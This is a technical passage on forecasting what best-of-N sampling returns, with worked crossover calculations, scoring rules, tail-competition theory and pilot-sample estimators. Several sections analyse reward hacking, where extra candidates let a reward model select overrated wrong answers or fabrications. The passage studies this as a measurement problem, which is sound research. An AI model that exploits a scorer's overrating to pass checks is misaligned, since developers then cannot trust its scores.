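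Aminian and colleagues recommend the soft version mainly for scorers that are poor guides to real quality, where always taking the top-rated candidate tends to select those the scorer overrates. A forecaster needs to know which version a system uses, because plain best-of-N by construction returns the highest-scoring of its N candidates, while a soft sampler sometimes returns a lower-scoring one.

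## Calculating the N at which the scorer forecast overtakes the generator forecast

Suppose that one in ten of the language model's headlines is a question, and that the click model rates every question above every headline that is not one. The site then publishes a question whenever at least one of the N candidates is a question, which has probability 1 − 0.9^N. That is 10% at N = 1, 41% at N = 5, 65% at N = 10 and 88% at N = 20. Somewhere in that range "it will be a question" becomes a better forecast than "it will look like an ordinary draw". Finding the point takes four steps:

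1. Name the prediction. Here it is that the published headline is a question, which anyone can check afterwards.
2. Write both forecasts as probabilities. The generator forecast gives a question 10% at every N, because that is its share of ordinary draws. The scorer forecast gives it 100%, or a little less if the forecaster allows for error.
3. Choose a measure of accuracy.
4. Solve for N. The sampler's true chance of publishing a question, which the rest of this example calls P, gives the average accuracy of each forecast. The crossover is the smallest N at which the scorer forecast does better.

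P rises with every extra candidate, so once the scorer forecast is ahead it stays ahead, though this can fail for a trait that the scorer only partly favors.

A forecaster who knows both the 10% and the click model's ranking could forecast the exact probability, 1 − 0.9^N, instead of choosing between the two forecasts. Calculating the crossover is still useful because it shows how large N has to be before the short description "it returns what the scorer likes" is safe to use without recalculating that probability.

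### Hit rate

The hit rate measures only whether a forecast named the right outcome, so each probability must first become a yes or a no. The generator forecast of 10% becomes "not a question", which is correct with probability 0.9^N. The scorer forecast becomes "a question", which is correct with probability 1 − 0.9^N. The scorer forecast is ahead when 0.9^N is below 0.5, so N must exceed ln 0.5/ln 0.9, or about 6.6. At N = 6, the scorer forecast is right 46.9% of the time and the generator forecast 53.1%. The scorer forecast overtakes it at N = 7, with 52.2% against 47.8%.

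Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the misclassification rate, which is one minus the hit rate, depends only on which side of 50% a probability falls. Scorer forecasts of 51% and 99% therefore have the same hit rate and the same crossover, although only the 99% forecast would justify a large bet.

### Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if a question appears and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. The scorer forecast of 100% scores 0 when a question appears and 1 when none does, for an average of 1 − P. The generator forecast of 10% scores 0.81 when a question appears and 0.01 when none does, for an average of 0.01 + 0.8P. The scorer forecast has the lower average when P is above 0.55. P is 0.522 at N = 7 and 0.570 at N = 8, so the scorer forecast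 overtakes the generator forecast at N = 8.

The threshold of 0.55 is halfway between the two forecasts, 10% and 100%. For any two forecasts, the one nearer the true probability P has the better average Brier score, because a forecast f scores P(1 − P) + (f − P)² on average and the first term is the same for every forecast. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) notes that, as a result, a forecast of zero for a rare event scores better than any forecast that is more than twice the true probability.

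Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers that consequence a reason to abandon the measure. His example is an event with a 10% chance, like a question at N = 1. One forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. The first gets the better expected Brier score, 0.1 against 0.1125 (lower is better). Jewson considers the first forecast disastrous because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, while the second is only somewhat too high. He argues for the log score, which gives the 0% forecast the worst possible result.

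### Log score

Under the log score, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits to Good in 1952, there is no N at which a forecast made with certainty overtakes the generator forecast. The score falls to minus infinity the first time a forecast of 100% is wrong, as with headlines A and B, and later successes cannot raise the average. Raising N makes failures rarer but does not eliminate them. At N = 50 the sampler fails to publish a question about once in 194 runs, which still gives a 40% chance of at least one failure in a hundred runs.

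Professional forecasters make this mistake too. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of daily solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a slightly better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193) and misclassification rate than those from Trinity College Dublin. But the Korean forecasts' average log score was infinitely bad, because at least one of them gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

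So the scorer forecast needs a stated error rate. With 1% set aside, the calculation runs:

1. When a question appears, the scorer forecast scores ln 0.99, or −0.01, and the generator forecast scores ln 0.1, or −2.30. The scorer forecast gains 2.29.
2. When no question appears, the scorer forecast scores ln 0.01, or −4.61, and the generator forecast scores ln 0.9, or −0.11. The scorer forecast loses 4.50.
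3. The scorer forecast is ahead on average when 2.29 × P is greater than 4.50 × (1 − P), which means P above 0.662.
4. P is 0.651 at N = 10 and 0.686 at N = 11, so the crossover is 11.

It is better to allow for error in the forecast, where everyone can see it, than to cap the penalty for a miss at ln 0.001. A score is proper if forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, gives a counterexample showing that a log score with a floor of 0.001 is not proper. In the headline example, the capped score ranks "certainly a question" above the exactly correct probability from N = 57 onward, where the true chance of a question reaches 99.75%.

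*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) provides a precedent for this in research on when to describe a system as pursuing a goal. It compares two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with balloons in it. One treats the triangle as heading for a balloon, and the other as reacting mechanically to whatever is in front of it. Under the goal description, the triangle takes a best step with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε. In one trial the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The goal description still predicted its path better, with a total log score of −72.0 against −83.5 for the mechanical description. If ε had been zero, the first wasted step would have ruled out the goal description.

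Orseau and colleagues average over many possible values of ε instead of guessing one. For a yes-or-no trait, averaging evenly over all error rates gives a probability of (k + 1)/(T + 2) that the next run will be a miss, after k misses in T runs. If the site has published a question in each of 20 runs at its current N, the forecaster should give a miss a probability of 1/22 and another question about 95%, but the record supports this forecast only at that N.

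### Bolder forecasts become justified later

The crossover depends heavily on how confident the scorer forecast is. All the figures below are for the same sampler and the same generator forecast of 10%:

| Scorer forecast's probability for a question | Crossover by hit rate | Crossover by Brier score | Crossover by log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
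| 99% | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| 100% | 7 | 8 | never |

Under the log score, raising the forecast's confidence from 90% to 99.9% doubles the number of candidates it needs. Under the Brier score, it adds one candidate, because 90% and 99.9% are nearly the same distance from the truth. Under the hit rate, the number doesn't change. So a forecaster can reasonably say "probably a question" at N = 7, but needs an N of at least 11 to say "almost certainly a question".

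The two measures disagree about which forecast is better, which is possible because neither forecast equals the true probability, 1 − 0.9^N. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) explains that strictly proper scores, under which only the true probability gets the best average score, all rank a perfect forecast first. They need not rank imperfect forecasts in the same order.

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* explains the direction in which the log score and the Brier score disagree. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount, the log score is better for the one with higher entropy, which for a yes-or-no trait is the one nearer 50%. So when the true probability is halfway between the two forecasts, the Brier score ties them and the log score favors the less confident one. A scorer forecast of 99% is more confident than the generator forecast of 10%, so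 it overtakes at a larger N under the log score than under the Brier score. A scorer forecast of 60% is less confident, so it overtakes at a smaller N. At 90% the two forecasts are equally confident, and all three measures give an N of 7.

Which measure to use depends on how bad a confident mistake would be. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Selten, who rejected the log score because it treats calling an extremely improbable event impossible as an unforgivable error. Selten seems right in the case of an editor who wants a rough idea of tomorrow's front page, and the Brier score is enough there. The log score is better for an engineer who will remove a safety check because the sampler "always" returns the safe kind of output,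 since one miss may matter more than a thousand successes.

### Which of two outputs is more likely?

Sometimes the forecaster is comparing two particular outputs. Headline b is typical of what the language model writes. Headline a is rarer, but the click model rates it higher. The forecaster wants to know how many candidates the language model must generate before the site is more likely to publish a than b.

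According to the output distribution, the sampler multiplies each headline's generator probability by F^(N−1) and by a factor that depends on how often candidates repeat. *BOND* shows that this second factor always lies between 1 and N. For individually improbable outputs it is close to N for both headlines, so it cancels when one divides their probabilities. What remains is:

log odds of a over b = generator's log odds of a over b + (N − 1) × log(F(a)/F(b))

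At N = 1 the odds are the generator's. Each further candidate multiplies them by F(a)/F(b). Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover:

N = 1 + log(generator's ratio of b to a)/log(F(a)/F(b))

Suppose the generator writes *b* 100 times as often as *a*, and *a* is at the 99.9th percentile of scores. If *b* is at the 90th percentile, each extra candidate multiplies the odds of selecting *a* over *b* by 0.999/0.90, or 1.11, and *a* catches up at an N of about 45. If *b* is at the 99th percentile, the multiplier is only 1.009, and *a* catches up at about 510. The click model scores *a* higher in both cases, and the generator favors *b* by the same factor. The catch-up point differs because about 10% of draws outscore *b* in the first case and only 1% do in the second.

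If b also scores higher than a, b stays ahead at every N. If the generator writes a more often than b, a is ahead from N = 1.

Headline a can overtake headline b and still be unlikely. If the generator's probability for b is one in a million, then at N = 510 the sampler outputs each headline about three times in a million runs. The formula is useful for choosing between two predictions, such as two wordings of a slogan, but it doesn't justify predicting either.

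The crossover is also sensitive to the percentiles. *BOND* warns that errors in estimated percentiles matter more as N grows, because the sampler's probabilities depend on the percentile raised to the power N − 1. In the second case above, putting b at the 98.5th percentile instead of the 99th lowers the crossover from 510 to about 330, and putting b at the 99.5th raises it to about 1,150. With an error of half a percentage point in either direction, the answer is useful only as an order of magnitude.

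The shortcut can be badly wrong for common outputs. In the example with generator probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 (the middle output) and 0.1 (the top output), the formula gives N = 18 as the point where the top output overtakes the middle one, but the exact distribution gives N = 7. The middle output often appears several times among the candidates, and the extra copies don't make it more likely to be selected, so the top output overtakes it sooner than the formula predicts. The formula always overestimates N when the lower-scoring output is the more common one, so its answer is then an upper limit.

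### One crossover or the whole curve?

A crossover is easy to quote and easy to misread. It says when one forecast becomes better than the other, not when it becomes good:

| N | Chance of a question | Brier score, generator forecast (10%) | Brier score, scorer forecast (100%) | Log score, generator forecast (10%) | Log score, scorer forecast (99%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | −0.33 | −4.15 |
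| 5 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.59 | −1.01 | −2.72 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.43 | −1.36 | −1.99 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.31 | −1.61 | −1.45 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.12 | −2.04 | −0.57 |
| 44 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.01 | −2.28 | −0.05 |

At N = 11, the 99% forecast has the better average log score, at −1.45. Someone who knew nothing about either model and said "50%" would score −0.69, and would beat both forecasts at every N from 3 to 18. In this range, a forecaster should soften the better of the two forecasts or work out the true probability.

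The curve also shows how quickly the certain forecast improves as N grows, information that the crossover alone doesn't give. The certain forecast's Brier score falls from 0.43 at the crossover, N = 8, to 0.12 at N = 20.

A single crossover value is enough when N is fixed, everyone will use the forecast for the same decision, and N is far from the crossover. At N = 200, for example, it is clear without a table that the site will publish a question. Otherwise it is better to give the accuracy of both forecasts at several values of N. If there is room for only one number, it should come with its conditions, as in "11, by log score, for a 99% forecast", because readers can't check a claim like "the sampler becomes a maximizer at 11" without them.

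### What a wrong forecast costs

None of the three measures accounts for how the forecast will be used. Suppose the site needs a sub-editor on duty whenever it publishes a question. Booking one unnecessarily wastes a shift, and having nobody there when a question appears means an embarrassing correction. It makes sense to book when the forecast probability of a question exceeds the loss from a wasted shift divided by the sum of the losses from a wasted shift and a correction.

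If the threshold for booking a shift is between 10% and 99%, an editor who trusts the 99% scorer forecast always books one, and an editor who trusts the 10% generator forecast never does. Always booking is cheaper when the true chance of a question is above the threshold. If a correction costs four times as much as a wasted shift, the threshold is 20% and the crossover is N = 3. If the two cost the same, the crossover is N = 7, the same as when the forecasts are compared by hit rate. If a wasted shift costs four times as much as a correction, the crossover is N = 16. When the threshold is below 10% or above 99%, both editors do the same thing, so the choice of forecast makes no difference.

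A Murphy diagram plots a forecast's average loss against the threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) explains that one forecast dominates another only if it is at least as good at every threshold. In the headline example, the 99% forecast becomes dominant at N = 44, when the true chance of a question exceeds 99%. From N = 2 to N = 43, some users would do better with the generator forecast and others with the scorer forecast.

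Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the usual measures are averages over this curve. The hit rate uses only the 50% threshold, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the log score puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%. Anyone who can estimate, even roughly, how bad each kind of mistake is would be better off using their own threshold.

Choosing the wrong forecast matters more when the trait is a fault. Suppose that 1% of the generator's answers contain a confident fabrication, and that the scorer wrongly rates these above all others but ranks everything else correctly. In a test on pairs of ordinary draws, the scorer would look excellent, because it errs only when exactly one of the two answers contains a fabrication, which happens in just under 2% of pairs. Yet the sampler returns a fabrication in about 10% of runs at N = 10 and 63% at N = 100, while the generator forecast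 is 1% at every N.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a scorer's quality by this kind of pairwise error, and confirm that even a scorer with a small error can lead the sampler to poor outputs when N is large. They also prove that, with a reasonably good generator and scorer, best-of-N at a well-chosen N wins against ordinary draws as often as any method using the same samples can. Adopting the scorer forecast at too small an N is therefore also a mistake. A developer who assumed at N = 10 that the sampler would return whatever answer the scorer overrates would reject a system that avoids the fabrication in nine runs out of ten, and would lose a real improvement in the other answers.

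## Forecasting a trait that the scorer favours only on average

The crossover calculation assumed that the click model rates every question above every other headline. Real scorers rarely favor a trait that consistently. More often, questions score higher on average, but many score badly and some other headlines score very well. The site then publishes a question only if the highest-scoring question among the N candidates beats the highest-scoring other headline.

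Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an output at score percentile F by N × F^(N−1). If the generator produces a trait with probability p, the sampler returns it with probability p × N × (the average of F^(N−1) over draws that have the trait). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a study of why training on human preferences makes language models too ready to agree with their users, compares the same average across two groups. Best-of-N makes a trait more common when this average is higher among outputs that have the trait than among those that lack it.

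At N = 2, the quantity to average is the percentile, so a median output counts about half as much as one near the top. Whether selection favors the trait therefore depends on the average percentile of the outputs that have it. At N = 1,000, an output at the 99.9th percentile counts about 8,400 times as much as one at the 99th. The result then depends almost entirely on the very top of each group, and a group can have a high average percentile with few outputs there.

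Even at N = 2, whether selection favours a trait depends on its average percentile, not its average score. Suppose nine in ten headlines phrased as questions score slightly below every other headline, and the tenth scores far above them. Questions could then have the higher average score, but they would lose 90% of their comparisons with other headlines, so drawing a second candidate would make the published headline less likely to be a question.

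### A worked case with exponential tails

Suppose that scores without the trait follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance of a score above s is e^(−s). Scores with the trait are exponential too, but with a larger mean k, so the chance is e^(−s/k). The N at which the trait starts to win can be estimated by finding where the two tails are equal:

1. One draw lacks the trait and scores above s with probability of about e^(−s), if p is small.
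2. One draw has the trait and scores above s with probability p × e^(−s/k).
3. The two probabilities are equal at s = k/(k − 1) × ln(1/p). Most draws that score above lower thresholds lack the trait, and most that score above higher thresholds have it.
4. At that score each probability is p^(k/(k−1)), so a draw of either kind exceeds it about once in ½ × (1/p)^(k/(k−1)) draws. With about that many candidates, the winner's score lands near the point where the tails cross.

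With p = 0.01 and k = 2, the tails cross at a score of 9.2 and the crossover is about 5,000 candidates. If the scorer always ranked candidates with the trait first, 69 would be enough for an even chance of selecting one. The crossover is much higher because a candidate with the trait beats one without it only two times out of three, and candidates without the trait outnumber those with it 99 to 1.

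| N | Chance of the trait if the scorer always ranks it first | Chance of the trait with exponential tails, k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 87% |

The exact probability passes 50% at about N = 7,400, so the estimate of 5,000 is right only as an order of magnitude. Real scores also won't be exactly exponential, which usually adds a larger error.

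The exponent k/(k − 1) makes the estimate very sensitive to how much the scorer favors the trait. At k = 3 the estimate is 500, and at k = 1.5 it is 500,000. The exponent also increases the effect of rarity. Making the trait ten times rarer multiplies the crossover by 10 when the scorer always ranks the trait first, by 100 at k = 2, and by 1,000 at k = 1.5.

At k = 2, the chance of the trait also approaches certainty slowly as N grows. Reaching 95% takes about 340,000 candidates, compared with 299 under the strict scorer, because the chance of a miss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N instead of exponentially. A forecaster who has just passed the crossover should therefore not expect near-certainty after a few more doublings of N.

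### Correct answers against incorrect ones

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the general theory for one important trait, correctness, on problems with checkable answers. A generator answers correctly with probability p, so N candidates contain about pN correct answers and (1 − p)N incorrect ones. A reward model scores every candidate, and the sampler succeeds if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring incorrect one.

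Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes how each of the two highest scores behaves as N grows. For most distributions in common use, the maximum of many draws settles into one of three shapes around a typical value that shifts with the number of draws. Yano and colleagues compare the gap between the two typical maxima with the random variation around them. There are three long-run outcomes:

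- If the gap grows without limit in favor of correct answers, accuracy approaches 100%.
- If it grows without limit in favor of incorrect answers, accuracy approaches zero.
- If the gap stays comparable to the random variation, accuracy settles somewhere in between.

If scores are Gaussian, the group with the larger standard deviation almost always supplies the top-scoring sample as N grows large, even if its mean is lower. In that limit, the means matter only when the standard deviations are equal, and the forecast's accuracy approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1 only when the two distributions are identical. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general ranking, in which a heavier type of tail takes priority over a larger spread, and a larger spread over a higher average.

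With other score distributions, the trait's frequency in the selected outputs can more easily level off between 0 and 1 as N grows. Suppose both groups have exponential tails with mean 1 and the trait adds one point to the score. At every score above 1, the odds of the trait are then e times the generator's odds. A trait with p = 0.01 therefore levels off at about 2.7%, even though the scorer favors it on average.

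The short run depends on something else. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer beats a random incorrect one more than half the time. For Gaussian scores this is the same as having the higher mean. Combining the short run with the long run gives four patterns:

| Correct answer against incorrect answer, one on one | Group that wins in the long run | Accuracy as N grows |
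| --- | --- | --- |
| Usually wins | Correct | Rises |
| Usually loses | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Usually wins | Incorrect | Rises, then falls |
| Usually loses | Incorrect | Falls |

Yano and colleagues call the rise followed by a fall "reward hacking", because extra candidates increasingly include wrong answers that the reward model overrates. The curve can change direction more than once, but only with a more complicated score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its conditions, the curve changes direction at most once. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that it can't change direction more often than the trait's share of candidates does as their score increases.

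The theory uses nothing about correctness except that it is a yes-or-no property, so it applies equally to questions, citations or capital letters.

### The Gaussian turnover formula

The highest of N Gaussian scores is typically around the mean plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation, the incorrect maximum starts lower and grows faster. Setting the two maxima equal and solving for N gives the turnover in Yano and colleagues' paper:

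N = exp((difference of means)² / (2 × (difference of standard deviations)²))

Suppose that half of the language model's headlines are questions. Their scores have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, because questions are reliably decent. Other headlines have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, because they include both duds and triumphs. The turnover formula gives exp(1.5²/(2 × 0.5²)), or 90. Direct calculation of the sampler's output gives:

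| N | Chance that the site publishes a question |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 10% |

The chance peaks near N = 11 and drops below 50% a little above N = 1,000, neither of which is close to 90. Yano and colleagues say the formula shows roughly where the incorrect maximum catches up, not the N with the best accuracy. The formula is also only a leading-order approximation. At N = 90 it puts the typical maximum 3 standard deviations above the mean, when the true average is about 2.5, so it overstates how fast both maxima grow.

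In this example, a scorer forecast of 80% for a question beats the generator forecast of 50% by Brier score only from N = 3 to about N = 180. Saying that the scorer forecast is better above N = 3 would therefore be badly wrong for a site that generates thousands of headlines.

The formula also omits the trait's frequency. It assumes that each group has N members, when one has pN and the other (1 − p)N. Yano and colleagues give a version that uses the actual group sizes, but it has to be solved numerically. When half the headlines are questions, that version gives 180 instead of 90. They left this version out of their method because it hardly changed the accuracy.

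Leaving out group sizes can reverse the forecast for a rare trait. If only 1% of headlines are questions and nothing else changes, the simple formula still gives 90, which suggests that questions win until then. The version with group sizes has no solution. A solution need not exist because, as Gui, Shao and colleagues show, the odds of a trait at any given score are the generator's odds times the ratio of the two groups' score densities. In this example that ratio never exceeds 3.7, so the sampler publishes a question less than 4% of the time at every N.

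### Tests on synthetic and real scores

Yano and colleagues first checked the theory on synthetic Gaussian scores, with generators that were correct 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. All four patterns appeared where the theory predicted them. They report that the formula's turnover also matched the best N well in the rise-and-fall case, though the headline example shows that this doesn't hold for every choice of means and spreads.

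For real scores, the researchers used a public collection of 10,000 responses per problem, covering 2,878 problem-generator pairs from mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. Six reward models scored the responses, and the researchers simulated each N by repeatedly drawing N responses from the 10,000.

The published summary statistics cover the six reward models on three combinations of generator and problem set, for 18 cases in total. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Across individual problems, correct answers had the higher mean 89% of the time. In 71% of problems they had both the higher mean and the smaller variance, in which case accuracy should rise and then fall as N grows if scores are Gaussian. In only 1.4% did they have the lower mean and the larger variance, in which case accuracy should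 fall before it recovers.

Over the range tested, accuracy did not collapse on most problems. With a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. On the problems that the researchers classed as reward hacking, accuracy stayed near 16% up to N = 512 and then fell to 4.9%. Gains on the other problems outweighed this steep decline, so it was not visible in the overall average.

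The 71% doesn't translate into widespread decline for at least two reasons. One is that the turnover can lie far beyond any N that someone would run. Putting the published means and variances into the formula gives a turnover at about 22 candidates for one reward model on grade-school mathematics and about 25,000 for the Qwen3-based one on harder problems. The second figure is very sensitive to rounding. The paper gives one of the variances as 12, which could be anything between 11.5 and 12.5, and that range is enough to move the turnover from about 210,000 down to about 5,000.

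The other reason is that variance reflects the spread at both ends of a distribution, but only the upper end affects which answer the sampler selects. On the grade-school problems, the incorrect answers' scores extended further below their average than above it for all six reward models. So some of their extra variance comes from bad answers with very low scores, which the sampler never selects.

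Gaussian curves also fit the full distributions only moderately well. On one set of problems, with the same Qwen3-based scorer, a plain Gaussian passed a goodness-of-fit test in 41% of cases for correct answers and 9% for incorrect ones. A skewed Gaussian passed in 56% and 41% of cases, respectively. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that the main body of reward scores is often skewed but the upper tail is close to Gaussian. The means and spreads in the turnover formula should therefore describe the upper tails, which a forecaster can fit from a pilot sample.

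Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a rule for stopping early. The rule fits two overlapping Gaussians to the scores as they come in, without knowing which answers are correct, and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct group. It stops sampling once the other group has the larger spread and N has passed the estimated turnover, but never before 32 candidates. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, this raised accuracy at N = 8,192 from 5.7% to 11.6% on the reward-hacking problems and from 34.3% to 35.0% overall, while cutting sampling by 32%. With the Qwen3-based model, it cut sampling by 28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The formula is evidently useful as a warning even when it can't give a precise N.

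### How often does the tail overturn the average?

Some researchers see the fall at much smaller N. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-N accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose and then fell as N went from 2 to 48. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same pattern on grade-school mathematics. Both papers propose remedies for reward hacking, so the researchers had reason to pick settings where it occurs.

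Gui, Shao and colleagues rarely found this pattern in a broader test of 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, correct answers were at least as common in the top eighth of scores as they were overall. The other six were all on one programming task. In one of them, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. In three others, every increase in N lowered accuracy, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. Four further reward models scored 256 answers to each of several hundred mathematics problems, and showed no statistically reliable fall in accuracy when given the question and answer in the usual format.

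This is good evidence that average preference is a decent guide at small N, but it can't rule out a reversal at larger N. Selection can make any group of outputs at most N times as likely, so if everything in the top ten-thousandth of scores were wrong, the effect at N = 32 would be at most 0.3 percentage points, too small for any experiment of that size to detect. At N = 10,000, those outputs would be selected about 63% of the time.

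The results of Gui, Shao and colleagues also show that even when a scorer favors a trait on average, increasing N can make the winner less likely to have it. Suppose a trait adds one point to the score of each draw that has it, half the draws have it, and the rest of the score is heavy-tailed noise (a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom). The share of winners with the trait peaks at N = 11 and then drifts back towards 50%, because the winner is increasingly the candidate with the largest noise value. The earlier *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) distinguished light-tailed errors, under which an extreme score still indicates quality, from heavy-tailed ones, under which it may not. With heavy tails, the generator forecast can become the better one again at large N.

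With the same generator and scorer, predicting that the output will have X because the scorer favours X on average can be right at N = 10 and wrong at N = 10,000. A forecaster should instead use the share of X among roughly the top 1/N of the generator's draws by score. A hundred scored draws show the top tenth well enough for N = 10, but they will almost certainly include nothing from the top ten-thousandth, which is needed for N = 10,000.

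## Estimating the crossover from a pilot sample

The calculations so far started from known quantities, such as how often the generator writes a question and how the scores of questions compare with those of other headlines. An editor with a language model and a click model knows none of these in advance but can measure them with a pilot sample, which is a set of m headlines that the language model writes for one article, each with its score. A single pilot gives an estimate of what the sampler would return at every N up to m:

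1. Draw m candidates from the generator, using the same prompt and settings as the sampler, and score them.
2. Rank them from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank m).
3. Give the candidate at rank i the weight C(i−1, N−1)/C(m, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.
4. Add up the weights of the candidates that have the trait. The total estimates the chance that the sampler's output has it.
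5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other values of N. The estimated crossover is the smallest N at which the total passes the threshold for the chosen measure of accuracy, such as 50% for the hit rate.

A candidate's weight is its chance of scoring highest in a random batch of N from the pilot. The candidate at rank i scores highest in a batch that contains it when the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates ranked below it. With m = 10 and N = 3, there are 120 possible batches. The top headline scores highest in 36 of them, the second in 28 and the third in 21, so their weights are 0.30, 0.23 and 0.175. The two lowest headlines have zero weight because any batch of three that contains either of them also contains a higher-scoring headline.

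*WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, explains why the estimate is unbiased. Each batch of N different pilot candidates is a fair run of the sampler, and averaging fair runs gives an unbiased estimate even when the runs overlap. To predict how much people would like the best of N answers, OpenAI replaced the trait with the rating from a second reward model, trained on separate data to account for the first model overrating the answers it picks. The predictions matched human preferences well for N up to 64. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* adds that the same draws can be reused for different values of N.

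Simulating the batches by drawing from the pilot with replacement makes the simulated winners score too low on average, because one headline can fill two places in a batch. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) also finds that counting subsets is unbiased, while an alternative estimator tends to underestimate. It notes that statisticians often accept some bias in exchange for less noise, so unbiasedness alone doesn't determine which estimator to use.

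Short answers often repeat within a pilot sample. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the combined weight of all copies of an output. That weight equals the sum of the copies' ordinary weights, so repeats need no special treatment. Ties matter only when outputs with the same score differ in the trait. If the sampler breaks ties at random, the tied candidates should share their weight equally.

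### Why the estimate becomes noisy

Suppose three of ten pilot headlines are questions, and they rank first, third and sixth by score. The second column below gives the estimated chance that the sampler returns a question. The third column gives the same estimate after the top two headlines swap places, which a tiny change in their scores could cause.

| N | Questions ranked 1st, 3rd and 6th from the top | Questions ranked 2nd, 3rd and 6th from the top |
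| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Measured by hit rate, the crossover is N = 3 in the first case, while in the second the estimated hit rate never reaches 50%. The top candidate's weight is always N/m, so at N = 5 half of the estimate depends on one headline. At N = 10 there is only one possible batch, so the estimate depends only on whether the top headline is a question.

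If the trait is equally common at all the scores that matter, the weighted estimate from a pilot of m candidates is about as precise as a plain count over 2m/N − 1 candidates. With m = 1,000, that is about 200 candidates at N = 10, 19 at N = 100 and 3 at N = 500. If half the top candidates have the trait, a standard error of 10 percentage points requires a pilot of about 13N candidates, and 5 points requires about 50N.

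Using rank weights is only modestly better than running the sampler. A thousand draws make ten separate batches of 100. The rank weights use all of the more than 10^139 possible batches, but these overlap so heavily that they give only about as much information as 19 separate ones.

Schweisthal and colleagues also found that precision falls as N grows. They estimate the true quality of the sampler's outputs by combining rank weights with predicted rewards and one observed reward per prompt. In a synthetic test, their 95% confidence intervals were 0.052 wide at N = 8 and 0.455 wide at N = 256. These widths don't apply directly to the plain rank weights, which are a simpler estimator.

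An error in the estimated chance can cause a much larger error in the crossover. In the earlier example with exponential tails, the chance of the trait rose from 24% to 55% between N = 1,000 and N = 10,000. At that rate, misjudging the chance by 10 points moves the crossover by a factor of about two. It is safer to report the range of N over which the estimated chance is within its margin of error of the threshold.

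When an editor has to read headlines to check for the trait, they need to read only the highest-scoring ones. With m = 1,000 and N = 100, the top 30 carry more than 95% of the weight, so reading about 30 is enough, although the click model must still score all 1,000.

### Forecasting beyond the pilot

Rank weights stop at N = m, because no batch can contain more candidates than the pilot. Forecasting best-of-10,000 from 100 scores requires an assumption about scores higher than any in the pilot. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, by Li, Qian and Mou, assumes that the upper tail is Gaussian. Most of the distribution can have any shape, but the top fraction α must match the top of a Gaussian curve with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. These describe the curve that fits the tail, so μ need not be the average score. With α at 20%, the value in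 the paper's experiments, the method is:

1. Take the top α/2 of the pilot scores, here the top 10%. Using only half of the assumed tail keeps the fit away from its lower edge, where the scores may not yet follow the curve.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of those top scores.
3. Work back to the full Gaussian. The top 10% of any Gaussian has mean μ + 1.755σ and standard deviation 0.411σ. Dividing the observed standard deviation by 0.411 gives σ, and subtracting 1.755σ from the observed mean gives μ.
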